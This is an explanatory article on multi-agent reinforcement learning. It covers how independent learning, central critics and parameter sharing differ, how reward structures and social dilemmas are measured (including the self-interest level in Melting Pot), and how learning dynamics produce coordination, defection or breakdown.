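# Competition and collaboration among independently trained reinforcement learning agents: how they are measured and what they do to group performance

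## Several learning agents in one environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. Everything the agent acts upon is called its environment. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts two or more agents in the same environment, where the actions of each can change what the others observe and earn. The agents then develop patterns of interaction that nobody programmed, known as emergent behaviour. For example, one agent may learn to wait for another or to get in its way. In *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018) treat the analysis of emergent behaviour as one of four lines of work in the field, and note that researchers in this line mostly run existing algorithms in shared environments and observe how the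 agents behave.

### From one agent to a Markov game

At each time step, a delivery robot in a warehouse observes part of its situation, such as its position and battery level, and picks an action (drive, load a parcel, dock at the charging point or wait). Its policy is the rule that turns observations into an action, or into a probability for each action. After acting, the robot receives a number called the reward, say 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise. The goal of training is to increase the return, the sum of the robot's rewards over an episode (here, one shift). Researchers usually discount that sum, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, one parcel delivered now and another two steps later give a return of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81.

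Now add a second robot and let both use the same charging point. If they try to dock in the same step, neither connects. What follows from robot A's decision to dock therefore depends on what robot B did at that moment, and the standard single-agent model, the Markov decision process, has no place for B's choice. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed a model from game theory instead. A Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, consists of:

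- a set of states (where both robots are, how full their batteries are, whether the charging point is free)
- a set of actions for each agent
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the actions of all agents together
- a reward function for each agent, which can also depend on everybody's actions
- a discount factor.

Each agent tries to maximise its own return. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, compares the multi-agent definition with the single-agent one symbol by symbol and finds two substitutions. The single action set becomes one set per agent, and the single reward becomes one reward per agent. These rewards may be identical, exactly opposed or anything in between. Littman worked out only the two-player case with opposed rewards, and acknowledged that this restriction rules out the study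 of cooperation.

The definition above lets every agent see the whole state. Robots rarely see all of it, and in most experiments each policy must rely on the agent's own observations or a history of them.

Results are harder to interpret with several agents than with one, because each agent's return depends on all the agents' policies. Garrido-Merchán works through a small game with two states and opposed rewards. One pair of policies gives the first player a return of 6.711 from the starting state, although that player can guarantee itself only 4.737 against the best possible opponent. The return is higher because the opponent is not playing its best reply. Similarly, robot A's return may rise because of what robot B does. The usual measure of group performance is the joint return, the sum of all agents' returns.

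### Independent learning, central critics and shared parameters

The simplest way to train the two robots is to run a single-agent algorithm on each. In this approach, called independent learning, each agent updates its policy from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

Independent Q-learning is the textbook case, and Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives it step by step. Each agent keeps a table of estimates, one for every combination of a history and an action, of the return it can expect from there. After each step it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards

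r + γ · (its highest estimate for any action at the next history),

where r is the reward it just received. The other agents appear nowhere in this rule. They still shape the result, as Amato points out, because the reward and the next observation depend on what everyone did.

Suppose that in some state robot B tries to dock 30 per cent of the time. To robot A, the charging point then fails in 30 per cent of attempts. Garrido-Merchán proves that as long as B's policy stays fixed, A faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with B's behaviour averaged into the transition probabilities and rewards. But B is learning too. Once B cuts its attempts to 5 per cent, A's estimates are out of date, which is why simultaneous learning can be unstable.

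One response is to use a central critic. Many algorithms divide an agent into an actor, which holds the policy, and a critic, which estimates how good the actor's choices are. Under independent learning, each critic receives only its own agent's history, whereas a central critic receives the histories and actions of all agents (Amato, 2024, *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*). The central critic scores the joint action, each actor adjusts its probabilities to raise this score, and the critic updates its estimates from the reward that follows. After training, only the actors are used, each working from its own history. Where the agents have different rewards, MADDPG, one algorithm of this family, trains a separate central critic for each agent. In the warehouse, when A fails to dock because B docked at the same time, a central critic receives both agents'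 actions, while A's own critic receives only A's action and the failure.

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a theoretical argument that a central critic does not necessarily make agents cooperate better than separate critics do, even though it uses more information in training.

In parameter sharing, several agents use one neural network, which is updated with experience from all of them. The agents can still behave differently because they observe different things, and designers often add an agent's number to the input so that the network can learn different behaviour for each agent. Amato does not count this as strictly decentralised training, because agents that learn separately in the real world have no common network to update.

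### What papers mean by "independent"

Papers use the word "independent" loosely, and the best-known example is independent PPO. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a learning algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested the independent version on combat tasks from a video game. They define independent learning much as above, and they do not count MAPPO, a PPO variant with a central critic, as independent. Yet their own agents share network parameters for both actors and critics. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) call PPO independent when the policy and the critic take only local inputs, and they too share parameters wherever the agents have the same observations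 and actions. Amato classes this standard form of independent PPO as centralised training.

On a combat map named "corridor", Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report a median win rate of 80 per cent for independent PPO and 0 for MAPPO, which uses a central critic, though they took the MAPPO figure from another team. Yu and colleagues found 98.4 per cent for independent PPO and either 98.4 or 100 for MAPPO, depending on the critic's input. The two papers disagree sharply about the effect of the central critic. In both, even the agents labelled "independent" shared parameters, so neither comparison shows how agents with entirely separate networks would have done.

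Usage also varies in more recent work. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) lists parameter-sharing versions of independent algorithms under decentralised training, though it marks them with a suffix. Amato notes that some papers labelled "fully decentralised" assume agents that communicate during both training and execution. Even when agents learn strictly separately, the methods Amato describes assume that they all run the same algorithm and update at the same time.

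Some researchers also use "independently trained" for agents that never met before the test. Two robots that learn side by side with separate networks are independent learners in the other sense, but they have adapted to each other throughout training. Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, paired agents from "independent training runs", meaning runs of one method that started from different random seeds. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the procedure, in which the parties agree only on a learning rule, not on seeds. Each party trains a complete team on its own, and the test, called cross-play, then combines members of different teams. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) also mixes agents from different implementations of the same algorithm.

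Such tests are used because agents trained together often settle on arbitrary conventions. Robots in one warehouse may learn that the robot coming from the north docks first, while robots in another learn that the one from the south does. If a robot from each warehouse is then paired, both may dock at once or both may wait.

Independent learning describes how agents update, whereas separately trained agents are those that come from different training runs and meet only afterwards. If two teams each train with a central critic in different runs, an agent from one team and an agent from the other are separately trained, but neither was an independent learner.

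### Coordination, cooperation, collaboration and competition

Researchers have no settled vocabulary for what such agents do together. Karam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems*, object that authors use cooperation, coordination and collaboration interchangeably, and they offer definitions. They define cooperation as a non-adversarial intention to contribute to a shared goal. Coordination adds an exchange of information that couples the robots' decisions. Collaboration requires both, plus a task that no single robot could do, such as moving a package too heavy for one. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) also ties cooperation to intention, but it classes an interaction as coordination rather than collaboration if one participant could still complete its own part after the other was removed.

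These definitions suit engineers who design a team for a known task. They suit learned behaviour less well. A trained policy does not come with a stated intention, and Karam and colleagues themselves concede that the notion is hard to pin down for engineered systems. They also leave competition out of their scope. Definitions in terms of actions and returns avoid both problems, because an experimenter can record actions and returns:

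- Coordination is dependence of the agents' actions on one another, whether or not anyone gains.
- Cooperation is acting in a way that raises other agents' returns.
- Collaboration is coordination that raises the joint return.
- Competition is raising one's own return in ways that lower another agent's.

The definition of coordination used here has precedents. *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes it as one agent's behaviour being informed by another's, and doesn't mention benefit. The definition of collaboration is wider than the one in robotics. If the two robots learn to take turns at the charging point and so deliver more parcels, they collaborate under this definition, even though either could deliver parcels alone, whereas Karam and colleagues would call that coordination.

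The warehouse example shows how the terms differ. The numbers below are invented, and each return is the undiscounted number of parcels a robot delivers in a shift. At first, both robots charge on fixed timetables that are not coordinated, and the robots often clash.

| Situation | Do the robots' actions depend on each other? | A's return | B's return | Joint return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetables, frequent clashes | No | 10 | 10 | 20 |
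| Larger batteries, charging hardly needed | No | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B always waits until A has charged | Yes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A stays docked until B turns away | Yes | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| The robot with more charge lets the other dock first | Yes | 13 | 13 | 26 |

The robots that ignore each other have the highest joint return, but this is because of their batteries, so high reward is not proof of teamwork. When B always waits for A, B does depend on A, since delaying A's charging also delays B's. Neither robot gains, because they lose as much time to waiting as they used to lose to clashes. When A holds on to the charging point, B retreats in response, so the robots coordinate, but only A benefits, and the pair delivers less than it did on fixed timetables. Both robots gain from their dependence on each other only in the last row.

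The categories can overlap. If A had delivered 17 parcels in the fourth row while B stayed at 5, the joint return would have been 22. Under the definitions above, this would be both collaboration and competition at B's expense. Reporting only the joint return would hide B's loss. Cooperation also doesn't require coordination. If A always leaves the charging point at 80 per cent, it can raise B's return without responding to B.

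### Three questions for a measurement

Behind these cases lie three questions, and each calls for a different comparison.

To test whether the interests of agents A and B conflict, one compares their returns across many ways the two could behave, including ways they never learned. If A's return tends to fall where B's rises, their interests conflict. The behaviour the agents learned is only one point in this comparison, so it is not enough on its own to tell whether their interests conflict.

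To test whether one agent affects another, the experimenter changes one agent's action or message, holds the rest of the situation the same, and checks whether the other agent acts differently. The size of that difference is the first agent's influence on the second. Because this measures only actions, it can miss effects on returns. For example, if robot B keeps to its timetable whatever happens, robot A has no influence on B's choices, but B still loses parcels when A occupies the charging point.

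Determining whether an interaction makes the group better off requires comparing the joint return with and without it, under otherwise equal conditions. The larger batteries in the table mean the conditions aren't equal, so the 40 parcels don't measure the value of taking turns. The result also depends on the baseline. Delivering 26 parcels is a gain of 6 over fixed timetables, but it would be a shortfall of 4 if a central scheduler could get 30 out of the same two robots.

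## How far the agents' rewards pull together or apart

Before training any agents on a small game, a researcher can tell whether their interests conflict, because the rewards for every combination of actions fit in one table. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose, once and at the same time, to cooperate or to defect. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (Rong and Halpern, 2018) uses a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but if both defect, they earn a total of 2 instead of the 6 they would earn by cooperating.

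### A common part and an opposed part

Write A for the first player's payoff and B for the second player's. Every two-player game is the sum of a common-interest game, in which both players get (A+B)/2, and a zero-sum game, in which the first player gets (A−B)/2 and the second loses the same amount. There is only one way to make this split, an observation that Rong and Halpern credit to Kalai and Kalai. For the prisoner's dilemma it gives:

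| First player | Second player | A | B | Common part (A+B)/2 | Zero-sum part (A−B)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first player's gain from defecting splits in the same way. Against a cooperator, defecting lowers the common part by 0.5 and raises the zero-sum part by 2.5, a net gain of 2. Against a defector, it lowers the common part by 1.5 and again raises the zero-sum part by 2.5, a net gain of 1. In this game, defecting always reduces the common part, but the gain in the zero-sum part is larger.

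If the players' payoffs A and B are equal everywhere, the game has no zero-sum part and the players are a team. If B is always −A, the game has no common part, as in the games Littman studied. Most games lie in between and are called mixed-motive games.

### Where the split misleads

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, object that this split can misrepresent a game's strategic structure. In one of their examples, each player gets 1 for one action and −1 for the other, regardless of what the other player does. Two robots in separate warehouses would be in this position if each earned 1 for working and lost 1 for idling. When the first works and the second idles, A is 1 and B is −1, so (A−B)/2 is 1 and the game appears partly competitive, even though neither robot can affect the other's reward.

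Their alternative starts from what a player gains by switching its own action while the others keep theirs. Any payoff that depends only on the other players' actions drops out of this comparison, and Candogan and colleagues call it the nonstrategic component. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, call two games strategically equivalent if they differ only in this component, since the players' best replies are then the same in both. The rest of the game divides into two further components:

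- In the potential component, a single function of everybody's actions, the potential, changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever player switches. The players' incentives are the same as if they all received the potential as their payoff.
- In the harmonic component, incentives run in circles. Matching pennies is an example: one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so after every outcome one of them would rather have switched.

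Candogan and colleagues prove that every finite game is the sum of these three components in exactly one way. A game with no harmonic component always has a pure equilibrium, in which each player takes one definite action and no player gains by switching alone. A game with no potential component almost never has one.

The prisoner's dilemma has no harmonic component. Its incentives match a potential that is 0 when both players cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both do. The first defection raises the potential by 2 and the second by 1, which is what the defecting player gains in each case. The dilemma comes from the nonstrategic component, which is a player's payoff averaged over its own two actions. This average is 4 if the other player cooperates and 0.5 if the other defects. Subtracting it leaves each player with −1 for mutual cooperation and 0.5 for mutual defection, while a lone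 defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator −0.5. Defecting still brings a gain of 2 or 1, but mutual defection now has the highest joint payoff, so there is no longer a dilemma.

So the potential/harmonic split describes the players' incentives but not how each player's choice affects the other. It can still help predict how learning will go. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) studies a simple learning rule in which each player gives its best reply to the average of the other's past actions. Play under this rule converges to an equilibrium in purely potential games and in purely harmonic ones, but not always in mixtures of the two. The paper proves that if a game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum or common-interest game, play converges for any weighting of that game's two components. The rule can still converge to a bad outcome, such as mutual defection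 in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Social dilemmas and how to draw them

Social dilemmas again take into account how an agent's actions affect others. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines a social dilemma by three inequalities that must hold for every agent i. Here Rᵢ is the agent's payoff, U is the sum of all payoffs, C and D are cooperating and defecting, and a is the actions of the others.

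1. The group does better if the agent cooperates, whatever the others do: U(C, a) > U(D, a) for every a.
2. The agent itself does better if it defects: Rᵢ(D, a) > Rᵢ(C, a). In a strict social dilemma this holds for every a, and in a partial one for at least one a.
3. The agent prefers everybody cooperating to everybody defecting: Rᵢ(C, …, C) > Rᵢ(D, …, D).

The prisoner's dilemma above is a strict social dilemma, with joint payoffs of 2, 5 and 6 for zero, one and two cooperators. The Stag Hunt is a partial one. Two hunters who go after a stag together do best, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing, so defecting is the better choice only if the other hunter defects too.

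Not everyone accepts the first inequality. Suppose a lone defector got 7 instead of 5. One defector and one cooperator would then earn 7 together, more than the 6 earned by two cooperators. The game would no longer qualify, even though both players would still be tempted to defect and would still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Willis and colleagues point out that definitions by Schelling and by Hughes and colleagues admit games in which the best joint result requires some agents to defect. The inequality also depends on measuring the group by the sum of payoffs. If the group were measured by the payoff of its worst-off player, even the original prisoner's dilemma would not qualify, because a player who switches to cooperating with a defector lowers the minimum from 1 to 0.

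A full payoff table becomes unmanageable with many agents. If the agents are interchangeable, a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, can replace it. The horizontal axis shows how many of the other agents cooperate. One line gives an agent's payoff if it cooperates, and another gives its payoff if it defects. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game that is easy to draw this way, in which each player either defects, taking 1 for itself, or cooperates, giving 1.5 to each of the other two.

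| Number of others who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cooperating | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Payoff from defecting | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

The line for defecting is above the line for cooperating everywhere, so the second inequality holds strictly. If the lines crossed, the dilemma would be at most partial, and if the line for cooperating were higher everywhere, nobody would be tempted to defect. The third inequality compares the right-hand end of the line for cooperating (3, when everybody cooperates) with the left-hand end of the line for defecting (1, when nobody does). The first inequality depends on the joint payoff, which researchers can add as a third curve. Here it rises from 3 with no cooperators to 5, 7 and then 9.

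### How much self-interest agents can keep

These inequalities sort games into dilemmas and non-dilemmas, but they don't show how severe a dilemma is. Willis and colleagues measure severity by how much of their reward the agents would have to share before cooperation became the better choice for each of them. In their scheme, known as reward exchange, each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then ends up with

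R′ᵢ = s · Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · (the sum of the other agents' rewards).

At s = 1, each agent keeps all of its own reward. At s = 1/n, where n is the number of agents, each receives the group average, which amounts to the team reward used in many experiments on cooperation. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while still preferring to cooperate whatever the others do.

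For the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, there are two cases to check:

- If the other player cooperates, cooperating brings 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3, and defecting brings 5s + 0(1 − s) = 5s. Cooperating is better if s is below 0.6.
- If the other player defects, cooperating brings 0s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 5s, and defecting brings 1. Cooperating is better if s is below 0.8.

Both conditions must hold, so the threshold is 0.6. At exactly 0.6, a player facing a cooperator is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Between 0.6 and 0.8, a player would cooperate with a defector but defect against a cooperator.

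This result connects to the common-interest/zero-sum split. With two players, the first player's reward after the exchange is sA + (1 − s)B, which equals the common part plus (2s − 1) times the zero-sum part. Reward exchange does not change the common part, but it shrinks the zero-sum part, which disappears at s = 0.5. At s = 0.6 the factor is 0.2, so the 2.5 that a player gains in the zero-sum part by defecting shrinks to 0.5, the same amount the player loses in the common part by defecting against a cooperator.

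The higher s* is, the less agents need to care about one another to stop defecting. Adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change s*, but changing the size of the temptation to defect does. In the version that Willis and colleagues analyse, a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, and s* is 0.75.

The value of s* also depends on how many agents there are and who affects whom. The three-player game in the table extends that two-player version and has an s* of 0.6. In another three-player variant, a cooperator gives the whole 3 to one particular neighbour. Its s* is also 0.6, because under equal sharing each agent gives part of its reward to an agent whose choice doesn't affect it. If each agent can instead give its share only to the agent whose cooperation it depends on, it can keep 0.75 of its reward. A low s* can therefore result partly from the equal-sharing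 rule.

### Estimating the level by training agents

A Markov game with thousands of steps has no payoff table from which to read s*. "Cooperate" and "defect" are whole policies in such a game, and these must be found first. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, find them by training. They look for the largest s at which agents that learn separately reach about as high a joint return as agents trained on the team reward.

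They used three environments from Melting Pot, a suite of simulated worlds for testing groups of agents:

- In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples worth 1 each from six patches. Apples regrow faster the more of them are left in a patch, and an empty patch never recovers.
- In Clean Up, seven agents also pick apples worth 1 each, but apples grow only if the river is clean enough. Pollution builds up over time, and at 40 per cent growth stops. Cleaning earns nothing directly.
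- In Externality Mushrooms, five agents eat mushrooms. A red one gives 1 to the eater, a green one gives 2 shared among everybody, a blue one gives 3 shared among everybody except the eater, and an orange one destroys red ones. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

Each agent learned with PPO and had its own small neural network with a memory. Learning was fully independent, with no parameter sharing, so that agents could settle into different roles. Each episode lasted 2,000 steps.

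Training followed a curriculum, a sequence of stages that become gradually harder. In the first phase, the agents kept all their rewards, and the researchers started with one agent and added others until the environment was full. In Clean Up, that first agent already knew how to clean and harvest. In the second phase, the researchers took the resulting policies and lowered s step by step until all rewards were shared equally. Every stage lasted 9,000 episodes, or 18 million steps, and the researchers ran the sequence with five random seeds. They chose this order because cooperation at a given value of s is stronger evidence when it comes from agents that had already settled into selfish behaviour than from agents trained from scratch.

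In the first phase, a single agent in Commons Harvest collected more apples than any larger group did. Groups of two to four still did well in all five runs, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven agents. An agent that picks an apple keeps the whole benefit, while all agents share the loss from slower regrowth, so each agent's share of that loss shrinks as the group grows. Overharvesting increased rewards at first, but once all the agents did it, they stripped the patches early in the episode and nothing grew back.

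To pick s* from the second phase, Willis and colleagues took the value of s with the highest mean joint return and compared the others with it. They used Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with a single reference group, and counted a mean as worse if its p-value was below 0.1. The estimate is the largest s that was not worse than the best. The decisive values were:

| Environment | Share kept (s) | Mean joint return | Standard deviation | p-value |
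|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 0.46 | 208 | 231 | 0.01 |
| | 0.33 | 295 | 171 | 0.01 |
| | 0.29 | 540 | 45 | best mean |
| | 0.25 | 510 | 48 | 0.17 |
| Clean Up | 0.33 | 3646 | 416 | 0.00 |
| | 0.29 | 4173 | 374 | 0.06 |
| | 0.25 | 4613 | 439 | best mean |
| | 0.22 | 4289 | 674 | 0.20 |

This puts s* between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. With seven agents, an agent that keeps 0.29 of its own reward gets two and a half times as much reward from an apple it picks as from an apple picked by any one of the others. In Clean Up, this ratio had to fall to two to one.

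In recordings from Clean Up before the exchange, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left to pick apples as soon as they appeared, and came back only when no more were growing. Afterwards, one of the three cleaned full-time, picking no apples and receiving only its share of the others' rewards.

In Externality Mushrooms, the joint return fell slightly when agents shared rewards. To find out why, Willis and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams from trained policies. For each environment, they chose one set of cooperative policies and one set of defecting policies, combined them in every proportion, and averaged the returns over 225 episodes per combination. In Commons Harvest, the defectors tended to take the last apple in a patch and always earned more than the cooperators, yet the joint return rose with every additional cooperator. Clean Up also met the conditions for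 a dilemma. Its joint return jumped when a second cooperator was added, because at least two agents must clean at once to reduce the pollution.

Externality Mushrooms did not meet the inequalities. The joint return was highest with one defector, which violates the first inequality, and in general the agents were better off cooperating. A green mushroom gives its eater less than a red one at first, but eating it leads to more green mushrooms, and everybody benefits when the other agents eat those. Even a purely selfish agent therefore does well to eat green. This is hard to see from the reward rules, which seem to set private gain against the common good.

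### How much depends on the learning algorithm

For a payoff table, s* follows from the payoffs alone. An estimate obtained by training also depends on what the algorithm manages to learn, and this effect can be large, as in the mushroom environment. When Willis and colleagues trained five selfish agents there from scratch, without the curriculum, PPO did not learn the advantage of green mushrooms, because the benefit arrives many steps after the bite. The agents ate almost only red ones and earned little, although each would have gained by switching. This was a failure of learning, not of the reward structure, though it could be mistaken for a social dilemma. With the curriculum, the agents first met green mushrooms in small groups, where each agent's share of the 2 points is larger, and they learned to eat them.

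The benchmark also depends on the algorithm. In Commons Harvest, seven agents with effectively a team reward still collected less than one agent alone. All seven would have been better off if one had harvested while the other six stayed in an empty corner. The estimate of s* is therefore the point at which less selfishness stops helping these particular learners, and their result there is below the best the environment allows. A better algorithm might find that division of labour and raise the benchmark. The agents might then have to share more, or less, to reach it.

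The amount of reward exchange agents need also depends on the policies they start with. As a check, Willis and colleagues trained new groups from policies that had only ever acted alone. As expected, these groups failed to cooperate without reward exchange and succeeded at s*. They also succeeded, though more slowly, at a value slightly above the estimated range. Agents that have already learned selfish behaviour evidently need more reward exchange to cooperate than agents that have only acted alone.

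Even the order of the two environments is uncertain. In Clean Up, the mean at s = 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, so it counted as worse at the cut-off of 0.1 but would not have at the more common cut-off of 0.05. Clean Up would then have had the same range as Commons Harvest. Five runs per setting are few for such a fine distinction. A much safer conclusion is that both environments contain a strong conflict, since selfish agents did clearly worse in both and had to give up around 70 per cent of their own rewards before the joint return reached its best level.

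All of these figures come from PPO, so they can't show how much of each threshold is due to the environment and how much to the algorithm. Repeating the procedure with other algorithms would help. The Schelling diagrams offer a partial check because they show whether an agent would earn more by switching from one policy to the other, even if PPO would not have found the switch. But they cover only the two kinds of policy used to make them. A policy that no training run produced could still make defection or cooperation more rewarding than the diagrams suggest.

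## How independent learning leads to coordination, defection or breakdown

In the mushroom environment, selfish PPO agents failed to learn a behaviour that would have increased each agent's reward. What independent learners end up doing therefore depends on the learning process as well as the rewards. That process is complicated mainly because whenever one agent learns, the environment changes for all the others.

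### Why an agent's environment shifts

For warehouse robot A, the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s is an average over everything robot B might do in the same step:

P_A(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_B(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here π_B(b | s) is the probability that B's current policy picks action b in state s, and P is the Markov game's transition function. With several other agents, each combination of their actions is weighted by the product of their individual probabilities. A's expected rewards are averaged the same way. P is fixed, but π_B changes as B updates its policy.

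When B cuts its docking attempts from 30 to 5 per cent, as in the earlier example, A's chance of connecting rises from 0.7 to 0.95. If A moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, ten more attempts will raise the estimate from 0.7 to only 0.86 on average. As A's estimate rises, A docks more often. B's attempts then fail more often, so B's estimates are out of date, and B's next update changes A's environment again.

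Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. Garrido-Merchán points out that the convergence guarantee for Q-learning does not apply to agents that learn at the same time.

Exploration, in which agents try actions at random, makes the changes harder to interpret. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives the probability that at least one of n agents explores at a given step as 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is each agent's probability of exploring. With seven agents and ε = 0.1, at least one agent explores in 52 per cent of steps. An agent whose reward suddenly drops can't tell whether a partner has changed its policy, a partner is exploring, or the environment itself is random.

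Such a loop may never settle. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-state version of matching pennies in which the state determines who wins if the coins match. When the agents optimised only immediate rewards, their policies followed closed cycles. At a discount factor of 0.95, the learning became chaotic, and runs whose starting probabilities differed by only 0.001 diverged. A small bonus for keeping choices random stopped the chaos, and all ten trajectories in that test converged to choosing heads half the time.

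### Settling for less in the climbing game

Learners can also settle on a poor outcome. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the standard example, the climbing game. Two agents, A and B, each have three actions and always receive the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest.

| | A plays a0 | A plays a1 | A plays a2 |
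|---|---|---|---|
| B plays b0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B plays b1 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| B plays b2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint outcome is 11, for a0 with b0. At the start of training, however, each agent faces a partner that picks its three actions about equally often. An independent learner's estimate for an action then approaches the average of the three payoffs that the action can bring:

| Action | Possible payoffs | Average |
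|---|---|---|
| a0 | 11, −30, 0 | −6.33 |
| a1 | −30, 7, 0 | −7.67 |
| a2 | 0, 6, 5 | 3.67 |
| b0 | 11, −30, 0 | −6.33 |
| b1 | −30, 7, 6 | −5.67 |
| b2 | 0, 0, 5 | 1.67 |

The action needed for the best outcome has the worst average payoff for B and the second worst for A. Garrido-Merchán calls this effect relative overgeneralisation. Both agents start to prefer their third action and earn 5.

The agents do not stay at the outcome worth 5, because B can do better alone by answering a2 with b1, for a payoff of 6. *QSIM*, a 2026 paper that still uses the game as a test, prints the same payoffs with the players swapped and describes the outcome worth 5 as a local optimum. B discovers the better reply only once A explores rarely enough. Suppose A plays a2 except in a share ε of rounds, which it splits evenly between a0 and a1. B then averages 5 − 5ε from b2 and 6 − 17.5ε from b1, so b1 is better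 only if ε is below 0.08. Once B has switched, A can raise the payoff from 6 to 7 by moving to a1, provided B explores in less than about 5 per cent of rounds.

Claus and Boutilier's learners followed this path, from 5 to 6 to 7, and then stopped. To reach 11, both would have to switch at once, because a lone switch to a0 or b0 gives −30. If B mixes b0 and b1, a0 becomes A's best reply only when B plays b0 in more than about 77 per cent of rounds. Claus and Boutilier prove that such learners almost surely reach an equilibrium if exploration fades suitably, but it need not be the best one. Although these agents miss the best outcome, they do collaborate, since adapting to each other raises their joint return.

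Knowing a partner's actions may not help an agent coordinate if it averages over them when choosing its own. Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that keep a separate estimate for every pair of actions. These learners can discover that a0 with b0 gives a reward of 11. But to choose an action, they average their estimates over what they expect their partner to do, which gives values close to an independent learner's. Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, found something similar when two predators hunted two prey on a grid. A central table of joint actions did worse than separate tables when each agent averaged over its partner's actions. When both predators instead took the best joint action in the table, capture time fell by 42 per cent on a small grid with faster prey and unlimited stamina. It did not improve on a larger grid, where the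 agents had mostly never tried the best joint action.

Independent learners do better if they give less weight to results that are worse than expected. In hysteretic Q-learning, an agent raises its estimates quickly and lowers them slowly, so a payoff of −30 caused by a partner's exploration lowers its estimate less. Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials of each algorithm. Ordinary independent Q-learning found the best outcome in 16 per cent of trials, even with carefully tuned exploration. Hysteretic Q-learning found it in 100 per cent, as did a more optimistic method that never lowers an estimate. Optimistic methods do worse when payoffs are random, because a lucky payoff can make a poor action look good. When one payoff in the table was random, hysteretic Q-learning succeeded in 82 per cent of trials and the fully optimistic method in 7 per cent. When all the payoffs were random, hysteretic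 Q-learning never succeeded.

### Many agents on a grid

The climbing game has two agents and a single state. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) examined how learning changes with both the number of agents and the size of the environment. The agents moved on a square grid with a single goal cell. Each lost 0.005 per step and gained 1 on reaching the goal. The grids measured 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells per side, and the density (agents per cell) ranged from about 0.03 to 0.5. Yamaguchi trained each of the 19 resulting combinations, which had between 2 and 288 agents, for up to 1,500 episodes with 50 random seeds.

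Yamaguchi reports a success rate and a stability index for each combination. The success rate is the share of test episodes in which all agents reach the goal. The stability index is 1 − v/v_max, where v is the variance of the prediction error during training and v_max is the largest such variance in any combination. The prediction error is the gap between an agent's estimate of its return and the target it moves that estimate towards. Yamaguchi uses v as a proxy for kernel drift, the paper's term for the change over time in the averaged probabilities P_A above.

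From these numbers Yamaguchi distinguishes three regimes:

- On small, sparsely populated grids, success and stability are both high.
- In a fragile region in between, agents repeatedly learn to reach the goal at similar times and then lose this ability again. An example is the 24-cell grid at the lowest density.
- On large or crowded grids, success falls to nearly zero and does not recover.

Despite the title, these agents are not independent learners in the sense used here. They share parameters, with a label in the input to tell them apart, and they train from a common replay buffer, which stores every agent's past experience. The results therefore show how one network performs when it controls many agents at once. Agents with separate networks might produce a different map.

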